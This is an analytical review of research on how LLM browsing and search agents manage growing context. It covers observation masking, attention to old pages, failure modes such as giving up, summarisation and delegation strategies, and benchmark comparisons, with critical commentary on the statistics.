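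A real reranker could not match these figures, because the simulation used the reference answers to identify relevant passages. Measuring how much a passage distracts a model also requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. Still, the simulation suggests a better target for training rerankers, since the ordinary reranker in the Wikipedia experiment raised the share of BM25's top-five results with a hard distractor from 37% to 49%.

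## Which pages a browsing agent still reads, and what hiding old ones does

Unlike the models in the experiments so far, a browsing agent finds its own documents, and pages it has already read soon make up most of its context. Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention agents give to those pages and found that only the latest tool results received much. Hiding older results raised accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points, but the strongest agents gained little or nothing. An agent may still need an old page even if it gives that page little attention.

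### Hiding tool results after five turns

The method, known as observation masking, keeps the tool results (observations) of the five most recent turns in the context and replaces older ones with a placeholder. The placeholder names the tool and the arguments the agent used, such as the words of a search query. The agent's reasoning and tool calls stay visible, as do error messages, which help it correct a malformed call. Every page also remains in a store outside the context, and the agent can reopen it from there. Five turns can hold a lot of text because most of the models could make several calls at once. In one example run, an agent made 38 calls in a single turn.

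Zhang and colleagues ran nine open models of 4 to 284 billion parameters with and without masking, for up to 500 turns per question. On BrowseComp-Plus, the agents searched with BM25, Qwen3-Embedding-8B or AgentIR-4B. AgentIR, a retriever trained for search agents, takes in the agent's current reasoning along with the query. Some models also searched the live web to answer 103 questions from GAIA, 100 from xbench-DeepSearch and 289 from BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp.

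Even without masking, three of these agents scored 11 to 13 points above the best published results for the same models and retrievers on BrowseComp-Plus. The gains from masking are therefore unlikely to come from fixing a badly built agent.

### Attention to pages and to reasoning

The researchers measured attention in 150 unmasked runs for each of three pairings: Qwen3.5-4B with BM25, Qwen3.5-9B with AgentIR, and Qwen3.6-35B with AgentIR. They recorded the attention weights at the first token of each reasoning step and added up the share that went to each earlier block of text.

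Tool results fill over 85% of the context by the end of a run but received 25.6% of the attention, while the agent's own earlier reasoning received 53.7%. If the same proportions held throughout these runs, a token of reasoning received around 12 times as much attention as a token from a tool result.

Results from the latest turn received about 10% of the attention, those from the turn before 1.7%, and older ones about 0.7% per turn. Attention to reasoning also peaked at the latest turn but rose again to about 4% at the oldest turns. Together, the older half of the results still received a fifth of the attention to results, or about 5% of the total.

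The agents followed a similar pattern when choosing which pages to open, mostly picking the newest page or the first one, and masking strengthened this tendency. The peak at the first page may come partly from the tool. Its specification gives the first page as the default, but according to its description, a call without a page number goes to the most recent one. If the analysis counted such calls as visits to the first page, the peak is too high.

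### How this differs from the U-shape in static tests

Attention to reasoning has a lopsided U-shape, much like the accuracy curves Liu and colleagues found, and the same features of the transformer may contribute to both. Attention to tool results drops for turns before the latest one and stays low.

In an agent's run, unlike in a static test, position and content also change together. The first block of reasoning usually breaks the question into parts and sets out a plan, so an agent may return to it for the plan rather than because it comes first. That block may also be longer than later ones, and a longer block receives more total attention even if each token receives the same amount.

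Zhang and colleagues argue that the rise at the oldest turns is unlikely to be an attention sink. The better reason to think so is that sinks usually form on the first tokens of a prompt, which here belong to the instructions, and the researchers counted those separately. The reason they give is that they added up attention over whole blocks instead of looking at single tokens, but one token could supply most of a block's total.

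Unlike a model in a static test, an agent that needs a page from the middle of its run can reopen it, which puts the text back at the end of its context.

### Gains for weak agents, little for strong ones

On BrowseComp-Plus, masking had these effects in 12 of the 17 combinations of model and retriever:

| Retriever | Model | Accuracy without → with masking | Change in points | Extra tool calls per question |
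|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Qwen3.5-4B | 23.6% → 29.9% | +6.3 | 48.8 |
| BM25 | Qwen3.5-9B | 28.9% → 35.5% | +6.6 | 32.7 |
| BM25 | gpt-oss-20b | 32.7% → 38.9% | +6.2 | 35.9 |
| BM25 | Qwen3.6-35B | 45.5% → 48.2% | +2.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | 46.1% → 55.7% | +9.6 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3.6-35B | 55.9% → 66.3% | +10.4 | 35.5 |
| AgentIR-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | 48.1% → 58.9% | +10.8 | 32.3 |
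| AgentIR-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | 62.9% → 74.6% | +11.7 | 53.5 |
| AgentIR-4B | Qwen3.6-35B | 72.5% → 76.2% | +3.7 | 21.4 |
| AgentIR-4B | gpt-oss-120b | 79.4% → 79.5% | +0.1 | 68.7 |
| AgentIR-4B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | 80.5% → 84.3% | +3.8 | 57.7 |
| AgentIR-4B | Tongyi-DeepResearch | 80.7% → 79.6% | −1.1 | 48.3 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a mismatch between what the retriever finds and what the model can pick out. BM25 retrieves so little evidence that removing other text helps only modestly. When a strong retriever supplies the evidence, a mid-level model benefits from having less text around it, but a model that already picks out the evidence gains little and may lose something it would have used.

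They describe the gain with BM25 as a plateau of about 6 points whatever the model, but Qwen3.6-35B gained only 2.7. That model's other results support the rest of their account better. Its gain rose to 10.4 points with the second retriever and fell to 3.7 with the strongest, so the rise and fall can't come only from comparing different models. Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B share an architecture and parameter count, yet with AgentIR the first gained 11.7 points and the second 3.7, so size doesn't explain the pattern either.

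Masking helps strong agents less partly because they have fewer wrong answers to correct. It raised DeepSeek's score by 3.8 points, removing 19% of its errors, close to the 21% it removed for Qwen3.5-4B with the same retriever. But gpt-oss-120b and Tongyi-DeepResearch had about as many errors to correct as DeepSeek and gained nothing. With masking, Tongyi answered nine fewer of the 830 questions correctly, a drop well within what chance could produce.

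On the live web, masking raised DeepSeek's scores by 0 to 1 point and those of the two small Qwen models by 1.9 to 7.0 points. It lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on GAIA from 72.8% to 68.0% but raised its score on xbench from 70.0% to 78.0%. The paper attributes this to the model already being too accurate on GAIA to benefit. That explanation is weakly supported, because the model's unmasked scores on the two benchmarks differ by less than 3 points, while the effects of masking differ by almost 13.

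Chance is a simpler explanation, at least for the loss. The 4.8-point drop on GAIA amounts to five questions. Even if masking had spoiled five answers and corrected none, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in 16. The eight-question gain on xbench is harder to judge without knowing how many answers changed each way. The models also generated text with some randomness, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

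An agent searching the live web can also find the test itself. In one xbench run, gpt-oss-120b opened a news article that printed the question and its answer. *Rufus-Air*, a 2026 report on training an open model, describes another agent whose developers blocked domains that might leak answers.

### Fixed and broken questions

A small net change can hide many changed answers. For Qwen3.5-35B with AgentIR, masking corrected about three answers for every one it made wrong. The net gain was 97 questions, which implies roughly 146 answers corrected and 49 made wrong. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio was about 1:1.

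Zhang and colleagues conclude that masking helps and harms gpt-oss-120b equally, but two identical runs would also differ on some questions, tending to do so equally in both directions. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found that individual answers switched between right and wrong when they reran agents with different context budgets, which they attribute partly to randomness. A 1:1 ratio therefore cannot show whether masking broke anything, though a 3:1 ratio would be much harder to explain as luck.

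On questions that agents answered correctly without masking but incorrectly with it, the masked runs used more tokens and turns. On questions that went from wrong to right, the masked runs used fewer tokens. The paper attributes the increase to agents searching again for pages they could no longer see. The same pattern would appear if agents take longer when they fail, with or without masking.

Masking made the agents search more in every BrowseComp-Plus combination, by 20 to 92 calls per question. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer searches rather than from a cleaner context, and the experiment can't separate the two because it doesn't hold the number of calls fixed. But more searching is not enough on its own. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, gpt-oss-20b made 91.6 extra calls and gained 5.7 points, while Qwen3.5-9B made 26.2 extra calls and gained 9.6 points.

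The agents probably made some calls only to find citations, because their instructions required them to cite sources by line number. In the xbench run with the leaked answer, gpt-oss-120b had what it needed by the eighth turn but spent more than fifty further turns looking for lines to cite.

### Measuring signal and noise in a run

To describe how much useful evidence an agent has in view, Zhang and colleagues define a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for each point in a run:

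$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{gold pages seen so far}}{\text{other pages seen so far} + 1}$$

An agent that has seen five pages, two of them gold, has a ratio of 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5. If it later has four gold pages among 40, the ratio is 4/(36 + 1), or about 0.11, even though it has found more evidence. In runs with AgentIR, the ratio tended to start high and fall as pages accumulated, while with BM25 it was low throughout.

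The researchers then tested whether an unmasked run contains signs that masking would fix it. They estimated the ratio from simple features, such as the number of pages and the amount of text. A classifier used this estimate and a measure of the run's size to pick out the questions that masking turned from wrong to right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.80 for DeepSeek with AgentIR, 0.74 for gpt-oss-120b with AgentIR and 0.54 for Qwen3.5-4B with BM25.

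In the paper's interpretation, masking helps strong agents on a recognisable group of long runs with sparse evidence. But the classifier may instead have learned to recognise failing runs. Masking can only fix wrong answers, and DeepSeek had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so most runs in the comparison group had succeeded. Qwen3.5-4B with BM25 had answered 76.4% wrongly, so recognising failure would not have helped the classifier much there.

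An agent could not use this classifier to decide when to mask, because its features include the total numbers of pages and turns in the run, which are known only once it ends.

### Little attention does not mean little use

Zhang and colleagues suggest that masking is fairly safe because it removes text the model has largely stopped reading. An agent may stop reading a page because it has already copied what it needed. In one of their runs, Qwen3.5-9B had to find how many hectares a politician had consolidated by his death in 1898. It found the line in a paper and wrote "404 ha" in its reasoning, after which it could have answered without the page. The page had been essential, so low attention to it afterwards would not be a measure of its value. This supports masking, as long as the agent writes down the right facts and uses them later.

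Masking old pages does not always help. Another question was when a Kenyan couple's relationship ended. According to an interview, it ended in June 2023 and the breakup was announced in August 2023. Without masking, gpt-oss-120b opened the interview and answered June. With masking, it saw the same dates in a search result but never opened the page, and later answered August from a news story about the announcement. The paper attributes the error to the removal of the search result. But the agent had written both dates in its reasoning on the third turn, and masking never removes reasoning, so the dates were still in the context. They were far from its end, though, while the most recent pages pointed to August.

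An agent's attention to its own notes can fade with distance, as it does for pages. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) inserted neutral text between a key finding in a model's reasoning and the model's answer. As the distance grew, the attention score from the answer to the finding fell steadily. The scores were taken before softmax, so competition from the added text does not explain the fall.

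For the three Qwen models, the attention figures cover only the quarter of layers that use ordinary attention. The other layers use linear attention, which needs less computation and may also carry information from old pages. The figures also cover only the first token of each reasoning step, and attention could look different when the model copies a date or fills in a tool call.

In *AgentKV*, Liu, Wong and colleagues (2026) found such differences in tool-using agents based on Qwen3 models. Their method saves memory by discarding stored tokens that seem unlikely to receive attention later. When they predicted this from only the most recent tokens, they kept few of the tokens in earlier tool results that later received attention. Adding samples from the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results raised the measured coverage of tool results from 0.042 to 0.175 at the smallest memory size.

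Even a complete record of attention would not show what the model used. A token's effect on the output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, so *AvoKV-E* (2026) warns that a token with little attention can still carry important content. *FaithEyes* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, calls attention "only a correlational proxy for reliance".

A more direct approach is to check whether the agent uses old results again. Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRender*, recorded runs in which GPT-4.1 kept its full history. They counted a tool result as reused if the model later repeated an identifier, such as a code or username, that had first appeared in it. They then worked out which reused results would still have been visible if the context had kept only the most recent results that fit in a 6,000-token history.

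Recent pages would have covered 86.0% of reuse in search tasks. For AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the figure was 63.8%, and it fell to 18.5% for results reused more than 25 turns after they arrived. The test misses ordinary names and paraphrases, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. Each search task combined eight simple questions, which may need less looking back than one BrowseComp question.

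When Kashmira and colleagues also considered relevance and which results the agent had already reused, the share still visible in search rose to 91.0%. The answer score rose from 48.5% to 53.1% with the same token limit. Some old pages were evidently worth keeping, and age alone was not the best way to choose them.

The clearest test of whether attention is linked to usefulness would be to mask old pages that received little attention in some runs and equally old pages that received more in others, but nobody seems to have run it. Zhang and colleagues note that Qwen3.5-9B with AgentIR, the pairing with the most attention to reasoning, gained more from masking than the other two pairings they measured. But three pairings are few, and they also differ in model and retriever, so many other explanations would fit.

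### Other agents and longer runs

Results from other search agents are consistent with this, though no study repeats the experiment exactly. Xia and colleagues found that GLM-5.0 scored 44.6% on BrowseComp with its full history and 54.2% when it kept only the latest turns and a summary of the rest. The summary may account for some of that gain.

In the technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an agent that kept the first and latest parts of its run scored 58.0% on 200 BrowseComp questions. Across the strategies the report compared, accuracy rose with the number of steps the agent took, so longer searches may explain part of the benefit. *Rufus-Air* (2026) compared 12 strategies, including selective clearing, and reported the best results when the agent wrote its findings in a scratchpad and kept only the current step in context.

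Masking also worked for software agents. In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8% of tasks with masking and 53.8% with summaries written by a language model. That result may not carry over to search agents, because their progress often exists only in their context, while a coding agent can save its progress in the files it edits. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) adds that a coding agent is just as vulnerable to losing a finding it has not yet written to a file.

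The attention data cover fairly short runs, averaging about 18 to 36 reasoning steps, and there seem to be no comparable measurements for runs of hundreds. The shares would have to change in runs that long. If each old turn's results kept receiving 0.7% of the attention, 100 turns would take 70%, leaving too little for the 53.7% that now goes to reasoning. Either each old page would receive less attention, or old pages would together take attention from the agent's own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested no leading commercial models, so it is unknown whether the strongest agents of 2026 would benefit from masking.

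## How search agents fail as their context grows

Some search agents do better when old pages are hidden, which suggests that a long history can hurt them but doesn't show how. Xia and colleagues tested four open models and found that the agents often gave up or gave an uncertain answer well before their context windows were full. Summarising or discarding the history made them search for longer and answer more questions correctly, though many of the longer searches ran out of turns. It is harder to tell whether the accumulated text makes agents stop early, because difficult questions also produce long searches.

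### Four ways for a search to end

The researchers tested GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 questions from BrowseComp, on BrowseComp-Plus and on xbench-DeepSearch. Each agent had its full context window and up to 100 turns, and most experiments ran five times. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each final answer and the reasoning just before it, then assigned the run to one of four end states:

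- **Gives up:** the agent states that it cannot solve the question and offers no clear answer.
- **Uncertain answer:** the agent answers, but its reasoning admits that it has not confirmed some of the clues.
- **Confident answer:** the agent believes that its answer, right or wrong, fits every clue.
- **No answer:** the agent reaches the limit on turns or context.

In one example of an uncertain answer, the agent had to name the 2005 governor of a state that has the lowest population density in its country, shares its state bird with another state and has a border of over 800 km with a neighbouring state. The agent answered Frank Murkowski of Alaska, although it had noted that Alaska shares neither its bird nor a border with another US state. The correct answer was an Indian governor, but the agent's final reasoning considered only American states.

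The judge agreed with human annotators on 98.7% of 300 runs. On BrowseComp, the runs ended as follows:

| Model | Correct | Gave up | Uncertain and wrong | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8% | 38.6% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6% | 18.6% | 26.2% | 10.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0% | 5.2% | 48.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0% | 19.8% | 33.6% | 11.6% |

Xia and colleagues group the two middle columns as inconclusive search failures. These made up 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs and at least 44% of every other model's. MiniMax-M2.5 rarely gave up but often guessed, while GLM-4.7 did the reverse, so whether an agent gives up or guesses may depend largely on the model.

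Inconclusive failures were less dominant on the other benchmarks. On xbench, all four models gave confident wrong answers more often (23–27% of runs) than inconclusive ones (14–22%). On BrowseComp-Plus, the answers that agents doubted were often correct. GLM-4.7 gave uncertain but correct answers in 13.0% of all runs, and uncertain wrong answers in only 1.8%.

### Stopping with room to spare

None of the BrowseComp runs in the table reached the limit on turns or context. GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 averaged fewer than 30 tool calls, and their page tool returned only extracts, so when they stopped early, their context was much less cluttered than it would have been with whole pages.

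Having Qwen3.5 summarise its history at 64,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window, reduced inconclusive failures from 53.4% of runs to 20.2%. A summary can only affect a run that gets that long, so without summaries, about a third of all runs probably passed 64,000 tokens before ending inconclusively.

Telling the agents to continue made almost no difference. With up to two such prompts per run, the share of inconclusive runs on BrowseComp fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. Xia and colleagues conclude that prompting has little effect unless the accumulated context also changes. The agents may also have been unable to generate useful new approaches, which a reminder to continue would not fix.

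### Long searches and hard questions

Accuracy fell sharply as runs grew longer, but this would happen even if length did no harm. Suppose an agent solves easy questions in 10 calls and fails hard ones after 40. Its long runs will be less accurate than its short ones only because their questions are harder.

To control for difficulty, the researchers ran each question five times and grouped questions by the model's own success rate: at least 80%, from 40% to just under 80%, and below 40%. Among the failed runs, inconclusive failures were common even in the two easier groups, especially on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. The agents therefore sometimes stopped on questions they could solve in another run.

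This comparison does not establish the cause, because an unlucky early search could both lengthen a run and leave the agent with nothing to report. The measure is also a share of failed runs, so it describes how agents fail but does not show that a longer context makes failure more likely. The easiest group provides little data, since each question can contribute at most one failure in five runs. Comparing short and long runs on the same question would control for difficulty more directly.

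The other control used a struggle score, the percentage of steps in which the agent reported repeated failure or no progress. A language model identified these steps by reading the agent's reasoning. Inconclusive failures were usually more common in runs with higher scores, even among runs of similar length, and in longer runs, even among those with similar scores.

Runs with the same percentage score can still contain different numbers of failed steps, though. At 30%, a 10-step run has three and a 60-step run has 18. The longer run might do worse because of the extra failures, because of its length or because its question is harder. The score also overlaps with the outcome it is meant to explain, because a step counts as a struggle if the agent says it still cannot find the answer, and agents say much the same when they give up.

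*TAEC* (2026) tested agents that search visual documents. On questions where the gold page was among the first five pages retrieved, an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash had an accuracy of 96.0% when it stopped after one search and 39.2% when it made nine or more. A more direct test kept the question and the retrieved pages the same and added 32,000 tokens of neutral text to the context of another agent design. Accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points.

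The added text caused a much smaller drop than the 57-point gap between short and long runs. Question difficulty may explain much of the rest, but real search results could also do more harm than neutral text because they contain wrong candidates, like the hard distractors in static tests. The two figures also come from different agent designs, so subtracting one from the other would not reliably estimate the effect of difficulty.

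### Summarising, discarding and delegating

Xia and colleagues compared several ways to stop the history from growing:

- **Summarising:** the agent replaces its history with a summary when it reaches a set length, after every ten turns, or when half of its last ten steps are struggles.
- **Discarding:** at a set length, the system deletes every tool result except the last.
- **Keeping the latest turns:** the system keeps the three most recent turns in full and removes older tool results, much like the masking that Zhang and colleagues tested. A variant also summarises the history at a set length.
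- **Delegating:** the main agent assigns part of the task to a sub-agent, which searches in its own context and returns only a summary of what it found.

For the methods that act at a set length, the limit was 32,000 tokens on BrowseComp and xbench, and 96,000 on BrowseComp-Plus. These are the BrowseComp results:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tool calls | Inconclusive failures | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
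| Qwen3.5 | Full history | 35.0% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | Discard | 44.6% | 40.8 | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | Keep latest turns | 43.8% | 40.5 | 33.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | Keep latest turns and summarise | 48.2% | 46.8 | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | Delegate | 54.0% | 57.4 | 6.4% | 30.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | Full history | 33.8% | 27.7 | 58.2% | 0.0% |
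| GLM-4.7 | Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 49.0% | 62.8 | 1.4% | 41.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | Discard | 46.0% | 46.3 | 33.6% | 10.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | Keep latest turns | 42.0% | 50.3 | 39.0% | 5.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | Keep latest turns and summarise | 44.6% | 50.1 | 31.0% | 12.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | Delegate | 44.0% | 65.8 | 3.8% | 42.6% |

Every method raised accuracy by at least 8 points but also led to more tool calls and more unfinished runs. Summaries reduced GLM-4.7's inconclusive failures by 56.8 points, while correct answers rose by 15.2 points, unfinished runs rose by 41.6 points, and confident wrong answers stayed at 8.0%. In net terms, about three quarters of the drop in inconclusive failures was offset by searches that ran out of turns.

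Sub-agents worked best for both Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.0 (GLM-5.0 scored 60.0% with them), but they did worse than summaries for GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues attribute this to GLM-4.7's weaker ability as an agent. But with full histories, GLM-4.7 scored only 1.2 points below Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, a gap smaller than either model's usual variation between runs, so GLM-4.7 may have a more specific weakness, such as choosing poor tasks for its sub-agents.

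The best method also changed with the benchmark. GLM-4.7 did best with summaries on BrowseComp, but on BrowseComp-Plus it did best when it kept only the latest turns, scoring 80.2% compared with 65.6% for the full history. Discarding old results raised its BrowseComp-Plus score to 77.2% with only about five extra calls per question. The share of runs with no answer fell from 7.6% to zero, so more than half of that gain could have come from runs that had hit a limit with the full history. These runs had probably filled the context window, because BrowseComp-Plus documents are long.

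### Summarising earlier without finding more answers

To test how much the size of the context matters, the researchers changed the length at which Qwen3.5 summarised its history on BrowseComp:

| Summarise at | Accuracy | Tool calls | Inconclusive failures | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 35.0% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0.0% |
| 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 41.7 | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| 48,000 tokens | 45.2% | 50.6 | 7.2% | 26.4% |
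| 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% |

Nearly all the gain in accuracy came with the 64,000-token limit. Halving the limit to 32,000 tokens added 16 tool calls per question but raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, and the standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.9 to 5.2 points. Meanwhile, inconclusive failures, in which the agent gave up, almost disappeared, but unfinished runs, in which it ran out of turns, more than doubled.

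Accuracy also rose slightly with lower limits, from 41.8% to 44.6% for discarding and from 44.2% to 48.2% for keeping the latest turns with a summary. A benefit of a few points is therefore plausible, though none of these differences is clearly larger than chance. Some of the unfinished runs might also have succeeded with more than 100 turns.

The inconclusive failure rate is therefore a poor measure of progress on its own. An agent that never gives up can still fail to find the answer, after using many more turns. A user may find a quick admission of failure more useful than a hundred turns that end without a reply.

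### More searching or less clutter

Xia and colleagues describe all these methods as ways to use more computation at answer time, so some of the gains could come from additional searching, as with masking. To compare methods using a similar amount of computation, they also ran full-history agents several times on the same question and combined the answers.

Qwen3.5 scored 52.7% on BrowseComp by majority vote over eight runs per question. One longer run with sub-agents was more efficient, scoring 54.0% with about 57 tool calls instead of the roughly 174 that eight full-history runs would make. This comparison still does not isolate the effect of clutter, because independent runs cannot build on each other's findings.

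The end states were useful for choosing between runs. Excluding runs that gave up or expressed doubt raised majority-vote accuracy from 52.7% to 62.3% for Qwen3.5 and from 52.3% to 56.3% for GLM-4.7. Qwen3.5's confident answers were right 78% of the time on BrowseComp, 69% on xbench and 98% on BrowseComp-Plus. On BrowseComp-Plus, the filter excluded about a fifth of Qwen3.5's correct answers because the agent had expressed doubt about them.

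With the same filter and number of tool calls, the best context management method still beat repeated full-history runs on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On xbench, full-history runs did as well or better. Picking the best method after seeing the results favours context management somewhat, but the comparison suggests that when many runs would otherwise end inconclusively, context management does more than increase the number of calls.

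### Ten whole pages from every search

Agents that read raw pages can reach the limit much sooner. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to compare several agent designs on 300 BrowseComp questions. In the simplest design, every search added up to 10,000 characters from each of ten web pages to the context. At four characters per token, that is up to 25,000 tokens per search, so eight searches could fill a 200,000-token window.

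This agent was allowed ten turns, but on most questions it filled its context window and then had to answer without tools. Its accuracy was 7.0%. With gpt-oss-120b in place of o3, the same design scored 3.3%, while the model alone scored 2.7% without any tool calls, so the search results barely helped.

Two other designs did much better with o3. Search-o1, which summarises the results of each search before adding them to the context, scored 48.3%. Nearly all its failures came from running out of tool calls. SLIM, designed by Yen and colleagues, scored 56.0%. It first shows the agent only titles, links and short snippets, then lets the agent open the most relevant section of a page. It also summarises the agent's whole history at regular intervals.

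The two designs also failed in different ways. SLIM's hallucination rate, measured only on wrong answers, was 19.0%, compared with 46.8% for Search-o1. Yen and colleagues attribute the lower rate to less noise in the context. But SLIM also abstained in 27.7% of runs, compared with 4.3% for Search-o1. As a result, SLIM gave a wrong answer in 16% of runs and Search-o1 in 47%. SLIM may have abstained on many questions where Search-o1 would have guessed.

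SLIM's many abstentions also show that a short context does not always prevent an agent from giving up. But in Xia and colleagues' experiments, regular summaries almost eliminated inconclusive failures on BrowseComp. The studies used different models, tools and turn limits, any of which could explain the different results.

### Failing after the answer has appeared

Search agents sometimes give up even after the search has found the answer. In 30.7% of SLIM's runs, the right answer appeared in a tool result but the agent did not use it. These runs make up about 70% of the failures, since 44.0% of all runs failed. The agent abstained in 27.7% of runs. Together, the ignored answers and abstentions add up to 58.4%, which is more than the total share of failures, so in at least 14.4% of all runs the agent abstained after the answer had appeared.

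"Answer ignored" is only an upper estimate of how often an agent overlooked adequate evidence, because the model that checked the tool results already knew the answer. Checking for a known answer is easier than the agent's task, since a list of fifty actors may include the correct name without giving the agent a reason to choose it.

*SearchAuditor* (2026) reports that in 25.0% of failures, the retrieved text contained the correct answer word for word. In only 22.8% did the search never find the decisive evidence. The remaining failures included cases where the agent mishandled possible answers or neglected some of the question's conditions.

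Among the eight agents in *SearchAuditor*, missing evidence caused 29–33% of failures for those that made the fewest tool calls and 16–19% for those that made the most. The paper concludes that as agents search more, the bottleneck moves from finding evidence to managing it over a longer context. This is plausible, but part of the shift is arithmetic. If more searching eliminates some failures caused by missing evidence, other kinds will make up a larger share even if they become no more common.

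*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that accuracy depended more on how much of the relevant evidence an agent had retrieved than on how many searches it ran or how much context it used. The agents often found useful evidence early but kept searching with little benefit, so stopping too soon may not be their main failure. An agent may give up on a question that it could solve in another run, and on a different question make dozens of calls after finding what it needs.

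An agent that repeats searches may have lost track of its history. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) gave search agents additional training on long-context questions built from their own past searches. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the share of near-repeat queries fell from 23.7% to 18.1%, and page visits rose from 11.3 to 21.3 per question. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of near-repeats fell less, from 27.6% to 25.2%. Better use of the context could explain these changes, but so could additional training of almost any kind.

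### Keeping the context small

Some agents learn to edit their own history as they search. In *LongSeeker*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to choose between leaving its history unchanged, summarising any stretch of it, keeping an exact quotation, deleting a step and abandoning a line of search. In one run, the agent had to identify a landlocked country from its literacy rate and a species of chameleon. It replaced its steps on Uganda with a note that the literacy figures did not fit, which kept the reason for ruling the country out.

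On 200 BrowseComp questions, LongSeeker's average context stayed below 15,000 tokens for up to 300 steps, while the context of DeepSeek-V3.2 with a full history grew steadily. A long search therefore does not require a long context, though the average at each step includes only the runs still running at that point.

LongSeeker answered 61.5% of these questions correctly, but its editing may not fully explain this score, because the agent could also discard its history and start again. Lu and colleagues separately compared three versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 with the same number of steps. One used LongSeeker's editing operations, one summarised its history, and one discarded it. The editing version scored highest, and longer searches cannot explain its advantage because the number of steps was equal. All three versions shortened the context, however, so the comparison does not show how much a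 full history harms performance.

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, did compare full and shortened histories. They trained Qwen3.5-9B as a search agent with all its tool results in view, or with only the latest five, and tested each version in the condition it had trained in:

| Model | xbench-DeepSearch | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Tool calls | Average final context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
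| Before this training | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% | – | – |
| Trained with all results | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% | 29.5 | 51,255 tokens |
| Trained with the latest five | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% | 54.9 | 19,303 tokens |

The version with only recent results scored 6 to 10 points higher than the version with all of them, while using less than half the context and making nearly twice as many tool calls. But training with all the results left the model slightly worse than before. The gap therefore partly reflects failed training, so it doesn't cleanly measure how much old results distract a finished agent.

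Nong and colleagues also checked whether removing old results lost important evidence. In 55 runs, the removed text contained evidence for the answer, and in 44 of them the agent had already recorded it in its reasoning. The other 11, where the evidence was lost, were all among the 32 runs with more than 40 tool calls. They identified this evidence by searching for the answer or its aliases, so they would miss lost facts that led towards the answer without naming it.

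## The same documents given in one prompt and found by an agent

Static tests and browsing tests usually have different questions and documents, so comparing their scores shows little about what changes when a model has to search. A few experiments come closer to a direct comparison. On BrowseComp questions, GPT-4.1 scored 93% when it received all the evidence and 35% when it had to find the evidence itself. Surrounding the evidence with other search results seems to lower scores far less. Scores also fell sharply in two other experiments, where a model had to work in several rounds or in a larger environment, but distractors can explain only part of those drops.

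### Evidence supplied or searched for

BrowseComp's questions come with answers but no supporting pages. To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search the web for pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking these pages, marking the text that justified each clue and searching for anything missing. BrowseComp-Plus keeps only the questions that passed this check. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, of which an average of 2.9 contain the answer and the rest support the clues that lead to it.

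To find hard distractors, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, then collected up to 100 Google results for each query. The final collection has an average of 76 hard distractors per question. Because each result came from a query about one part of the question, it may match one clue but not the others.

Chen and colleagues then compared two models in both conditions:

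| Model | All evidence in the prompt | Searching with BM25 | Searching with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3% | 3.5% | 10.4% |

For 50 questions, the evidence did not fit in Qwen3-32B's context window. On the rest it scored about 89%, not far below GPT-4.1.

The agent's low score is more likely due to missing evidence than to distractors. GPT-4.1's searches with the better retriever found only 37% of the evidence documents. They returned at most 22,000 tokens per question, while six documents of average length would fill about 49,000, so the agent had less text to read than the model that received the evidence. Distraction could still explain part of the gap, because the prompts with the evidence contained no distractors.

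The agents also saw only a short extract from each result. Giving GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents raised its score to 43.6%, so the short extracts explain some of the gap but not most of it. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question, although it was instructed to search, so its score mainly reflects its failure to search.

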